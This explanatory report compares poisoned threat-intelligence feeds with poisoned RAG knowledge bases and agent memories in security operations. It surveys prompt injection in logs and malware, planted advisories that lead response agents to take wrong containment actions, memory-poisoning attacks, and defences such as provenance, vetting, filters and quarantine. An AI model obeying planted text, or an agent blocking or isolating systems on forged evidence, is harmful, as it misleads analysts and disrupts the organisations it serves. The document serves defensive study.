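Qwen 2.5 7B followed the instruction in every run with ten logs and one planted entry, whether or not the entry was disguised. Phi-3 Mini followed it in 2.4% of runs across all nine conditions, but it may be worse at following instructions of any kind. The system's prompt contained no warning that logs might include commands, and all five models are much weaker than current commercial ones.

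### Wrong actions by response agents

An agent that responds to attacks can disconnect a computer itself, whereas a misleading summary does harm only if somebody relies on it. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested such agents in simulated incidents. An attacker sends a deceptive email, uses stolen login details, moves to another machine, and tries to copy data out. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains or reset user accounts. Every incident contains planted text, and containment scores depend on the agent's actions, not its written report.

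Barnes first tested four models on 40 incidents each. A follow-up, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026), extended the test to eight models. Depending on the model, agents took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 97.5% of incidents. Each wrong action is a false alarm with immediate consequences, much like a harmless domain on an automatic blocklist.

The percentages are easy to misread because every incident also contained a real attack, which the models correctly identified whenever they acted. GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake in 82.5% of incidents, but only about 30% of its containment actions were wrong (about 0.43 wrong actions for each correct one).

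Planted text did not cause all of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 habitually isolated the machine that the attacker had moved to and blocked harmless billing and personnel domains, often without looking for evidence about them first. Barnes ran no comparison without planted text, so the overall error rate does not measure how much the text contributed.

A separate, more useful measure here is the number of incidents in which an agent acted on a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in planted text.

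| Type of planted text | Share of incidents, across eight models |
|---|---|
| Obvious command to ignore instructions | 0–7.5% |
| False advisory or log entry that fits the incident | 15–45% |
| Multi-step or multilingual text | 0–15% |

The most effective type is the one that most closely resembles a fabricated threat report. Opus 4.6 acted on it in 45% of incidents and Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5%, compared with 20% for the older Sonnet 4.5, so a newer model was not necessarily safer. With only 40 incidents per model, small differences don't mean much. The paper also lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty level it used, and does not explain how it got 40 incidents from them.

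Sonnet 4.6 looked for trusted evidence before 72% of its containment actions, the highest share of any model, yet it acted wrongly in 92.5% of incidents. Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious and tied for the lowest error rate, but it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 incidents, and in all 15 the attacker reached the stage of copying data out.

### From a hostile file to a poisoned knowledge base

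Text inside a malware sample does not have to outrank other passages to reach the model, as a planted threat report does, because the analyst has already chosen the file. The model reads the text unless the tool removes it or stops before reaching it. The attacker can also guess the likely question, which is whether the file is malicious. However, the text normally affects only the analysis of that file.

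Prompt injection becomes knowledge-base poisoning if the system stores the injected text, or an answer based on it, and retrieves it later. Suppose a malware sample contacts update-portal.example and contains text that persuades an assistant to call both the file and the domain harmless. The assistant saves its summary in the knowledge base. A week later, another analyst asks about the domain, and the system retrieves the summary.

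The saved summary could be harder to detect than the original text because it contains no commands for a filter to find and its recorded source is the organisation's own assistant. The summary would also remain after the malware sample was deleted, like the derived descriptions that He's filter missed.

The log-summariser test already combines the two attacks, because the system stored the planted entry and retrieved it in response to a question. GhostJacking comes close to combining them, since the text stays in a log until an analyst asks an agent to review it.

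Some assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the technology company Conscia warns that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the same danger from hidden text on a web page. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GhostJacking could also leave lasting changes in an agent's memory.

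### No confirmed case of a poisoned threat-intelligence knowledge base

A news search in early December 2026 found no confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a threat-intelligence knowledge base. The closest results were warnings about memory poisoning, including O'Flaherty's article. A single search could easily miss a case, and victims have reasons not to disclose one.

The record of prompt injection in malware is stronger because researchers have the files, but it probably overrepresents failed attempts. Check Point, SentinelLABS and ESET could describe their samples only because somebody had recognised them as suspicious. Researchers might never have examined a file that fooled an AI analyst.

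Of these three, only Check Point reported how any model responded, and it tested models from 2025. The Gaslight sample is on VirusTotal, so researchers could test current analysis tools on its invented messages without waiting for a victim to report an attack.

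## How retrieval differs from indicator matching

Poisoned knowledge bases and polluted feeds fail for several of the same reasons. Both take in material that outsiders can write, and often do so automatically. Microsoft's systems turned altered files into signatures, and a RAG system embeds a new document without checking whether it is true. Users also rely on checks that somebody else may never have made. A partner company copied Microsoft's bad signature, much as a coding agent in Tenet's test trusted the false "fix" that Sentry's agent had passed on. Apparent agreement can also mislead in both. Fourteen products called Panda's harmless file Bredolab after one vendor's mistake, and all five of PoisonedRAG's passages come from one attacker.

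The differences begin once the false item is inside.

### How far one false item reaches

A false blocklist entry for supplier.example affects only the lookups that match it. Anyone with the logs can find every affected event by searching for one string. A planted passage p reaches the model for any question q that satisfies

cos(q, p) > cₖ(q),

where cₖ(q) is the similarity of the kth-best other passage. Nobody can list these questions in advance, because the result depends on how users word them and on what else the knowledge base holds.

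*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* shows that one planted military rule can be retrieved for different queries. The rule ordered all drones and robots to the north gate, using words common to many kinds of mission, such as "perimeter" and "checkpoint". It ranked first for a command to secure all the gates, with a similarity of 0.844 against 0.832 for the best genuine rule. It ranked third for a report of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, which was high enough to be retrieved because the system retrieved three rules. However, the attacker knew which embedding model the system used, and one rule is much less likely to be retrieved for such varied queries in a large knowledge base.

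Retrieving a false passage can do damage even if the model ignores its instructions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures retrieval separately, because a document that resembles the question can push genuine evidence out of the top-k results. Blocklists don't have this problem, since adding one entry never removes another.

Some systems also fetch items linked to the ones they retrieve. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of poisoning through agents' memories, a search returned 12 facts, none of them planted. The system then added seven linked records of earlier conversations, one of which contained the planted text. A filter that inspected only the search results would have missed it.

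### Arguments, explanations and commands

A blocklist entry contains one claim, that an item is malicious. A retrieved passage can also contain reasons to believe its claim and explanations for the evidence against it. In the RAGRank test, for example, the blog post attributed future alerts to a browser extension.

*DenialRAG* (2026) tests a single passage that presents its false answer as the correction of an error. The attack succeeded 87–93% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small model, and did not weaken as the researchers added genuine passages. They always included the planted passage in the prompt, so these figures measure how often it misled the model, not how often a system would retrieve it.

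A retrieved passage can also contain a command. If somebody adds the line "ignore the other entries" to a blocklist, the firewall will reject the line or look for a domain of that name, and either way it will treat the other entries as before. A language model has no fixed rule for separating instructions from data. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text, and has to work out from the wording and layout which parts to obey. Developers can train models to follow the operator and can put markers around the passages, but the markers are text too, and the Gaslight malware included text meant to imitate them.

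Evidence is mixed on whether commands work better than false claims. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks, mostly on GPT-4o-mini. On the Natural Questions dataset, planted commands succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG's false claims. In Barnes's simulated incidents, however, newer models seldom followed obvious commands but often acted on false advisories.

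*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) provides another comparison, in which agents received outdated company policies alongside the current ones. When the system prompt contained no rule against the harmful action, agents followed three outdated policies in 87% of trials, but a stored command to grant access in only 64%. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the wording alone may not explain the gap. A filter that looks only for commands would still miss the more effective texts in both of these tests.

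### Few genuine reports about a new threat

Other entries on a blocklist have no effect on whether a false one matches. In a knowledge base, the amount of genuine material matters a great deal. Zhang, Xin and colleagues repeated their tests after adding more documents that contained the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate collapsed:

| Dataset | Original collection | More correct documents | Many more |
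|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |

In the original Natural Questions collection, usually only one of the top five passages the system retrieved contained the correct answer, which left plenty of room for planted ones. Adding correct documents meant that a planted passage needed a higher similarity to the query to be retrieved, and it gave the model more evidence against any planted passages it did receive. But CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each planted passage as effective as possible, still succeeded 44% of the time on the largest version of MS MARCO.

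By contrast, a single false report could be the only passage that mentions a newly registered attack domain.

A test on public chatbots shows how easily one page can fill such a gap. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts. It ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put its author first, citing a championship that does not exist. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo later found that Google's answer had changed to say no such journalists were known, but by then the hoax was news, so the topic had genuine coverage. The chatbots searched the web, not a curated collection of threat reports, and few people had any reason to contradict the post.

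### How models weigh conflicting evidence

A firewall with supplier.example on its blocklist will block the domain even if ten good reports describe it as harmless. A model that receives the blocklist entry along with those reports can detect the contradiction, compare the sources, cite the one it relied on or decline to answer. These abilities are advantages over a matching rule, but recent experiments show that models use them unevenly.

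Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed. The first had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the second in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, which account it would accept. They then swapped the records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

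| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify which source had been more reliable, but two of them barely used that information. A larger shift toward the more reliable source is not always safer, because these conflicts had no correct answer and a model that always follows the source with the better record would also follow an attacker who had patiently built up a good record.

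The study also varied whether two agreeing reports came from separate observations or from the same one, a distinction that counting VirusTotal flags misses. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by less than one point in that test but by 42 when the same kind of evidence was arranged differently. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognise copied reports in a SOC.

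For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about each source in the prompt raised the effect of swapping their records from 1 point to 26. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. The same changes had almost no effect on the 9B version. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, 11 of the 13 models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. An assistant that can check a report against the company's own logs is therefore much better placed than one that has only competing reports.

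Models may also give too much weight to newer information. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed recency more consistently than stated reliability. Recency is often a sensible guide in threat intelligence, but an attacker can easily publish after everyone else.

Repetition is another weakness. Schuster and colleagues showed models one table from a government source and two identical tables that contradicted it. The two tables shifted the models' choices by 30 points when both came from the same social media account and by 34 points when they came from different accounts. A single table attributed to both accounts shifted the choices by only 6 points, so the models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut this effect by up to 79%.

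In the same study, the average probability that a model gave to the abstention option, "Can't be answered", also varied, from 0.2% to 59%.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

An analyst can trace an indicator match directly to the entry that caused it. A wrong answer from a RAG system is harder to trace because it may have several causes, including a planted passage, an honest mistake in a genuine one, and the model's own error.

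One way to test whether a passage caused an answer is to remove it and ask again. Dahal and Xiong planted five passages for each of 100 questions, and 90 of the answers changed to the attacker's claim. After they removed the planted passages, 87 of the 90 changed back. In another test, a single planted passage was enough in 57 of 60 successful attacks. Removal is therefore a good test, but Dahal and Xiong already knew which passages to remove.

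*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which searches the knowledge base for the texts that produced a wrong answer after a user reports it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to identify the exact characters responsible, using a log of what the system retrieved. Both methods start only after somebody doubts an answer, so they may come too late when a tool has wrongly cleared something as safe.

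*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method meant to detect the attack before the model answers. TRACE finds the words in each retrieved passage that most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. At a sensitive setting, it detected 95–100% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three small models, compared with 85–99% for RAGForensics. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88% and raised false alarms on 13% of harmless questions.

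TRACE's false alarms rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the same correct answer. That test used only 17 questions, but the result makes sense because several genuine reports about one attack will repeat the same domain. TRACE also needs access to the model's weights, and an attack that uses only one passage contains no repetition for it to find.

### What survives deletion

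Removing a false indicator from every feed can take months, as Raznet expected for MahsaAlert's domain. But each copy contains the same string, so a subscriber can search for it, delete it and rerun the match against old logs. A language model may have reworded a false claim in a summary, a ticket or the memory an agent keeps between conversations, so a search for the original wording might miss it.

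In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system deletes a record but keeps a summary of it. They gave an agent an invented secret code, built a summary of its memory and deleted the original message. One direct question then recovered the code in 68% of cases on one test set and 64% on another. Agents that had never received the code never produced it, and neither did agents without a summary.

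Searching for the complete code would sometimes have missed what remained. In a second experiment, the memory held only the code's parts, in separate records, and the rule for combining them. Three small models still reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases. When the researchers deleted every summary based on the original message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero in the settings tested. This worked because they had a complete record of which summary came from which message. They were studying privacy, but a planted claim about a domain could survive in the same way.

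Real memory systems may not keep such a record. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. New memories can draw on older ones, and the store does not record that one paraphrases another. Deleted text can also remain in backups and index files, and one version of mem0, a popular memory system, copied it into a history table. Asking the model to forget does not replace deletion, because Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that models retained information even when they claimed to have forgotten it.

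Some memories reach the model without a search. In *MemoryDojo*, an agent's first session saved an instruction planted in an email to a part of its memory that the system always includes in the prompt. The instruction was still there before session 20. TechRadar describes MINJA, an attack that plants false memories through ordinary questions, without access to the memory store. It planted them more than 95% of the time and achieved its final goal more than 70% of the time, though a later paper called the test conditions idealised.

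Marking a record as withdrawn may not be enough either. Shen and colleagues tested how five memory systems handled policies that an organisation had replaced. Two systems, one of them with a default protection switched off, returned both the old and new policies and always ranked the old one first. Agents then took the harmful action in 43% of trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, because the text they received did not show which policy was outdated. Given that omission, it is unsurprising that vulnerability had no clear relation to model capability. Filtering out revoked records before the agent saw them reduced the rate to zero.

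### One false claim in both systems

Suppose an attacker claims that supplier.example, a domain belonging to a harmless supplier, controls a piece of malware. The example has to be a false alarm because a blocklist cannot falsely label something as safe. One company receives the claim as a line in its blocklist, and another receives it as a report in its assistant's knowledge base. Both discover the mistake after five days.

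The numbers in this example are invented. At the first company, staff look up the domain 400 times a day, so the firewall blocks 2,000 lookups in five days. At the second, the assistant retrieves the report for 60 questions: 10 about the domain, 20 about the supplier's software and 30 about the malware. It repeats the false claim in 24 answers. Analysts copy 10 of these answers into tickets and use one to write a detection rule. The assistant saves 4 as summaries. The system later retrieves those summaries, without the original report, for 15 more questions and gives 5 more wrong answers.

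| | Blocklist | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 2,000 blocked lookups | 24 wrong answers to 60 questions |
| Effect through saved summaries | None | 5 wrong answers to 15 questions |
| Finding what went wrong | Search the logs for one domain | Check 75 retrieval records and rerun the questions |
| Items to delete or correct | 1 line | 1 report, 4 summaries, 10 tickets and 1 detection rule |

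The blocklist does more damage at first, but staff who cannot reach their supplier will probably complain on the first day. The firewall also picks up the corrected list within minutes. The second company has 16 items to fix instead of one, and it may have to rerun some questions several times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

If the second company deletes only the report, the detection rule will keep flagging supplier.example. If the company has not recorded which passages the assistant retrieved, it can search its files for the domain name, but that search will miss a summary that mentions only "the supplier's update server".

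## Which feed defences carry over to retrieval

Feed operators can check an indicator before it takes effect, but RAG researchers have done little work on that stage. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 cover attacks that start with the knowledge base. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus on protecting or repairing it. Feed operators' experience is therefore most useful for protecting the knowledge base, although some of their methods work only because an indicator is a short string with one fixed meaning.

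### Provenance

A STIX indicator can name its creator, so a recipient can choose to accept entries only from certain organisations. CISA (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, explains how to filter by creator in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), its service for exchanging indicators, for example by selecting indicators whose creators belong to the energy, utilities or government sectors. But according to CISA's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS*, the service anonymises submissions by default, so a recipient may not learn which organisation sent an entry.

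MISP can protect an event with cryptographic signatures. The receiving server then rejects an update unless it carries a valid signature from one of the keys listed with the event. This stops an intermediate server from altering the event, but it doesn't show that the event is accurate. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) mentions a trusted organisation that an attacker has taken over. An event from such an organisation could be false and would still carry a valid signature.

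The same checks work on documents. In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on securing the data that AI systems use. They recommend tracking where data came from, comparing hashes to detect changes, and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. A SOC can apply all three to a threat report as easily as to training data.

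Provenance carries over fully to RAG with two additions, and it has the same limit as in MISP. A signature covers a whole file, but RAG retrieves short passages, so the system has to verify the file before splitting it and then store the source's identity with each passage. The system also has to apply any rule about sources before it builds the prompt, because a model may still follow a passage marked as untrusted.

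### Vetting

Intelligence services have long used the Admiralty system, which grades the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. MISP users can attach both grades to an event as tags. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) uses only the half that concerns information. For an indicator that a contributor has marked as malicious, the software makes up to four checks and stops at the first match:

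1. If the indicator is on a list of known harmless items, its grade is "Improbable" (10 on a scale of 100).
2. If CISA has observed it, for example through a sensor on a network it protects, the grade is "Confirmed" (90).
3. If an analyst has already verified it, the grade is "Probably True" (70).
4. If another source confirms it, the grade is "Possibly True" (50). Otherwise it is "Doubtfully True" (30).

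CISA attaches the result to other organisations' submissions as an opinion, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". CISA says humans also review some submissions.

The scoring ignores the contributor's reputation, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting 99 correct indicators before a false one. But a sighting is weak evidence when traffic can be forged. If somebody sent packets to a protected network with a Tor relay's address as the forged source, a sensor could record the address and the software could grade it "Confirmed". A Yahoo mail server like those on the GRIZZLY STEPPE list could get the same grade if staff on a protected network used it and it was missing from the list of harmless items.

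New threats have the opposite problem, because an indicator that nobody else has reported gets a 30, which CISA translates as "disagree" even when it has no evidence against the indicator. A recipient who accepts only "neutral" or better will discard the first report of a real attack along with a newly planted one. RAGRank gives little authority to a new author's first report for much the same reason.

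AIS has prioritised speed over validation from the start. OODA Loop's *Advancing cybersecurity through automated indicator sharing* (2016) quotes an explanation that a service can have only two of volume, velocity and validation, and that participants would validate the indicators themselves anyway. The grades came later and help participants with that validation.

The service is still running but now depends on very few contributors. The DHS inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the number of shared indicators and defensive measures rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. One private cybersecurity platform supplied 89% of the public collection, so a systematic error on that platform would affect most of what participants receive. The number of participants had fallen from 304 in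 2020 to 105.

CISA told the auditors that it had no near-term plans to end AIS and would finish evaluating its costs and benefits by June 2026. CyberScoop reported that CISA considers itself authorised to run the service even if the 2015 law on sharing threat information expires, provided that Congress funds it. The law also protects companies from liability when they share. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps those protections in place until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035. If the protections lapse, AIS could lose more contributors and become less able to corroborate reports.

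Vetting carries over only partly to RAG. RAG-H's trust bands and RAGRank's authority scores are close counterparts, but they give one grade to a whole document, which may contain twenty correct statements and a false one. It would be worth having software extract a report's domains and run CISA's four checks on each. Software could not check the claim that a browser extension explains the alerts in the same way, because no list or sensor record contains an equivalent entry to compare.

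### Allowlists

MISP's warninglists contain items that often cause false alarms, such as public DNS servers, popular websites and the address ranges of large cloud providers. When a contributor adds one of these to an event, MISP displays a warning, and an administrator can exclude it from the data sent to firewalls. Excluding such items would have removed the most disruptive kind of entry on the GRIZZLY STEPPE list, but a small supplier's domain is unlikely to be on any warninglist.

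Allowlists have no simple equivalent for prose. A false claim about Yahoo can be worded in any number of ways, so it can't be matched against a list as the string "yahoo.com" can. Many sentences about a well-known service are also true in one report and false in another, and an organisation can't list every harmless statement in advance.

A list of approved documents is possible if the collection is small and seldom changes. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, a second model judges whether an attack has succeeded by checking the rules given to the mission planner against a verified copy of the 60 genuine rules, and it treats any rule not in the copy as planted. But an organisation with a complete verified copy could answer from that copy instead. Such a list would also exclude much of what makes threat intelligence useful, which is largely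 reports that nobody has yet verified.

Allowlists carry over partly, as a check on the actions an assistant proposes. If it proposes to block supplier.example, ordinary software can look for the domain on the company's allowlist before the firewall acts. The check works however persuasive the planted report was, because it only compares strings. It prevents false alarms about listed items, but it doesn't prevent false clearances or correct the assistant's written answer.

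### Ageing

Because IP addresses change hands, old entries can become false alarms. Iklody and colleagues therefore designed a score for MISP that falls with time:

score = base · (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)).

Here t is the time since the last sighting, τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, and δ sets the shape of the decline. The base combines the contributor's confidence tags with the recipient's trust in the source:

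base = w · tags + (100 − w) · source,

where w is the weight given to the tags, and "tags" and "source" range from 0 to 1.

Suppose w is 50, the tags give 0.75, and the recipient's trust in the source is 0.85. The base is then 37.5 + 42.5 = 80. With τ = 30 days and δ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the score after t days is 80 · (1 − (t/30)²). It is about 71 after 10 days, 44 after 20 and 0 after 30. If the firewall blocks addresses that score at least 50, it stops blocking this one after about 18 days.

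The slow start suits an address that an attacker is probably still using. Setting δ to 2 instead would make the score fall quickly at first, to about 34 after 10 days. File hashes need little or no decay because a hash always identifies the same file.

A new sighting resets the score to its base, so an attacker who can forge one every 18 days can keep a harmless address on the blocklist. Detection systems can also report their matches to MISP automatically. If a system is in alert-only mode, staff who visit a wrongly listed website may therefore renew its entry. The most troublesome false entries could then last longest, until somebody marks them as false.

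Parts of a threat report go out of date at different rates. Paine and colleagues rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Changing a file hash may only require recompiling a program, whereas changing a method of attack takes a lot of work. A three-year-old report may therefore contain useless addresses alongside an excellent description of how a group works. RAGRank applies its decay of 1% a month to the whole document, which is too slow for the addresses and may be too fast for the description.

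Ageing carries over partly. A system could attach an expiry date to each domain or address in a report and leave the rest of the text without one. It should calculate those dates from when somebody observed the activity, not from publication, or an attacker could refresh an old claim by republishing it.

### Corroboration

A MISP sighting records that somebody has observed an indicator. Sightings can corroborate a report, but they are scarce. In January 2018, the community that Iklody and colleagues studied had 1,048,405 attributes and only 10,219 sightings, including 30 confirmed false positives. Fewer than 1% of attributes could therefore have had a sighting. The platform also found 260,896 correlations between shared data, but some of these, such as matching flags on VirusTotal, may come from copying.

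RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to retrieved passages. The model answers the question once from each passage alone, and the system combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt the answer drawn from it, but it cannot be used to discredit the other passages or make the model ignore them. This should also stop InceptionRAG's attack, which splits a falsehood between two passages, because neither half produces the false answer by itself.

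Suppose the system retrieves k = 5 passages and chooses its answer by a simple vote among them. Of these passages, m are planted and a are genuine passages with the correct answer. The rest do not answer the question and are not counted. This protection fails, and the attacker wins, if m > a.

| Planted | Genuine with the answer | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Correct, 4 votes to 1 |
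| 2 | 3 | 0 | Correct, 3 votes to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Attacker wins, 3 votes to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Attacker wins, 2 votes to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | Attacker wins, 1 vote to 0 |

An attacker with three planted passages always wins. Two are often enough, because genuine passages on the right subject may not contain the answer. If each of the three genuine passages has a 50% chance of containing it, the attacker wins when at most one does (probability 1/8 + 3/8 = 50%) and ties when exactly two do (3/8). In the last row, which resembles a planted report about a new attack domain, a single passage decides the result.

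The system could require at least three votes before it answers. It would then abstain on a lone planted report, but also on a lone genuine warning. The rule counts passages rather than authors, so three reports by one attacker would pass.

Unlike filters that look for suspicious wording, RobustRAG can guarantee that some answers are correct, within a set limit on corrupted passages. Xu and colleagues report that this guarantee covered 69–71% of its answers on one multiple-choice dataset, compared with 31–38% when the same dataset's questions were open-ended. The guarantee requires the genuine evidence to outweigh the planted evidence, which may not be the case for a new threat.

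Corroboration partly carries over. It works well against one bad report on a subject that many sources cover, if those sources did not copy each other.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

Some defences try to remove planted passages before the model answers. TrustRAG, by Zhou and colleagues, groups similar passages to find suspicious clusters and then has the model compare what remains with its own knowledge. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks:

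- Clustering: A second embedding model turns the retrieved passages into vectors. Software sorts them into groups and keeps the largest group.
- Wording: Software removes a passage if its opening nearly repeats the question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do.
- Knowledge: A language model answers the question from memory. It then removes passages that strongly contradict this answer, unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update.

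By default, TRIS uses the slow knowledge check only when the other two disagree. The researchers tested PoisonedRAG with 100 questions from each dataset, five planted passages per question, and 50 retrieved passages. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then the share of correct answers.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
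| RobustRAG | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the older defences. Bin Munir and colleagues used a simplified RobustRAG and ran TrustRAG without its knowledge check. Their TrustRAG may also differ from the original, because they describe it as ranking passages by a learned trust score, which doesn't match the description above. RobustRAG's 5% accuracy on HotpotQA is probably misleading too, because in a smaller test with a better setting it answered 67% of those questions correctly and let only 3% of attacks succeed.

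An attacker can defeat the wording check by rephrasing the question instead of copying it. On Natural Questions, nearly all rephrased passages still reached the top 50, and the check removed almost none of them. With only the clustering and wording checks, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Always running the knowledge check reduced this to 15% but added 16–19 seconds per question. In another test with 30 questions, where the attacker also varied the false statements, attacks succeeded on 10 questions (33%) against TRIS with all three checks and on 9 (30%) against TrustRAG with its knowledge check.

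The knowledge check helps little with a new threat because the model's training data doesn't cover it. In a test of 10 questions about events after the model's training, the check removed no documents. The other two checks removed all 30 planted passages, but that was easier because the attacker had not adapted. Stories like ToxicRAG's, which present the false answer as a recent correction, might also pass as legitimate updates.

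Attacks on TRIS succeeded 85–93% of the time when the system retrieved only five passages, but only 3–4% of the time when it retrieved ten or more. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the failures at five passages to unreliable clustering of so few passages. Another likely cause is that TRIS restores all the passages if its checks would remove every one. When all five are planted, it would be safer to abstain.

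Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a filter that measures how densely a passage repeats words from the question and its likely answer. They report accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned system. But a genuine security advisory may be just as dense, since a short warning about update-portal.example will repeat the domain and the name of the malware.

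These filters resemble the ones antivirus vendors built after 2013, which also looked for known features of bad samples. They are useful against careless attackers. Evidence that is hard to forge, such as a completed connection in the company's own logs, is a better basis for trusting a claim because the attacker cannot produce it by rewriting a paragraph.

### Quarantine

A feed operator can test a new indicator by letting it raise alerts but not block anything. If the indicator matches the webmail server that half the staff use, the alerts will quickly reveal the mistake. Paine and colleagues describe the choice between logging, monitoring and blocking as depending on how much the defender knows about the indicator. Organisations can also receive outside events on a staging server and copy only the ones they want into their main system. MISP supports this by letting administrators pick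 individual events from a connected server.

Quarantine carries over fully to a RAG system, as long as the system also holds back summaries and other text derived from the quarantined reports. The system can keep these reports in a staging index, a separate store for reports that the assistant does not search until somebody has checked them. This is safer than automatic deletion, which the defence for the 60 military rules uses, because a quarantined report is easy to restore. If a filter permanently deletes a genuine rule by mistake, somebody has to notice the gap and repair it.

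The alert-only trial does not carry over to retrieval. A team can spot a wrongly listed domain when it matches harmless traffic, but a report has no effect until somebody asks a relevant question. The team could replay old questions with the new report included and look for answers that change. This would miss a false report published before its domain appears in an attack, as in the RAGRank test, because no old question concerns that domain.

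Quarantine also delays genuine warnings. Let p be the share of reports that are planted, c the chance that a check catches a planted one, and m the chance that a reported attack reaches the organisation during the delay. Let H be the harm from accepting a planted report and M the harm from receiving a genuine warning too late. Holding every report is worthwhile if

p · c · H > (1 − p) · m · M.

Suppose that one report in 1,000 is planted, the check catches half of them, and the attack arrives during the delay 2% of the time. Then H must be about 40 times M. If the threat is new and spreading fast, that 2% might be 20%, and H would have to be about 400 times M. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a SOC would not want to hold every report for days. It could hold reports from unknown sources and immediately admit those from a few verified sources.

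The SOC could also make the delay less harmful by showing the analyst a link to any quarantined report that mentions the domain, without giving the text to the model. The analyst would still get the warning, and the report could not influence the assistant's answer. A planted report could still mislead the analyst, but it would be clearly labelled as unchecked.

Human approval of actions carries over partly. As with RAG-H, a person can stop a harmful block but may never learn that a threat was wrongly cleared.

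### Retraction

Only the creator of a STIX indicator can revoke it, and revocation is permanent. Other organisations can publish an opinion that disagrees with the indicator. Revocation works only if recipients fetch the update and their software stops using the indicator. MahsaAlert's experience suggests that this can be slow when many companies keep their own copies.

Iklody and colleagues point out that people who block traffic want no false positives, while researchers may want to keep them as a record of what attackers and defenders did. A feed can meet both needs by removing a false entry from the blocklist but keeping it in the feed's history, instead of deleting it everywhere.

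RAG systems need the same separation, and it is safest to keep withdrawn reports in an archive that the assistant cannot search. Xu and colleagues list two methods that could help a team find the answers and summaries that used a withdrawn report. *Who Taught the Lie?* scores how much each retrieved passage contributed to a wrong answer. *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptographic records to link an answer to its evidence, which could let the team look up every answer based on the report.

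Retraction therefore carries over only partly. Removing a passage is easy, but even a complete record inside the assistant will not show that an analyst copied a sentence into an email.

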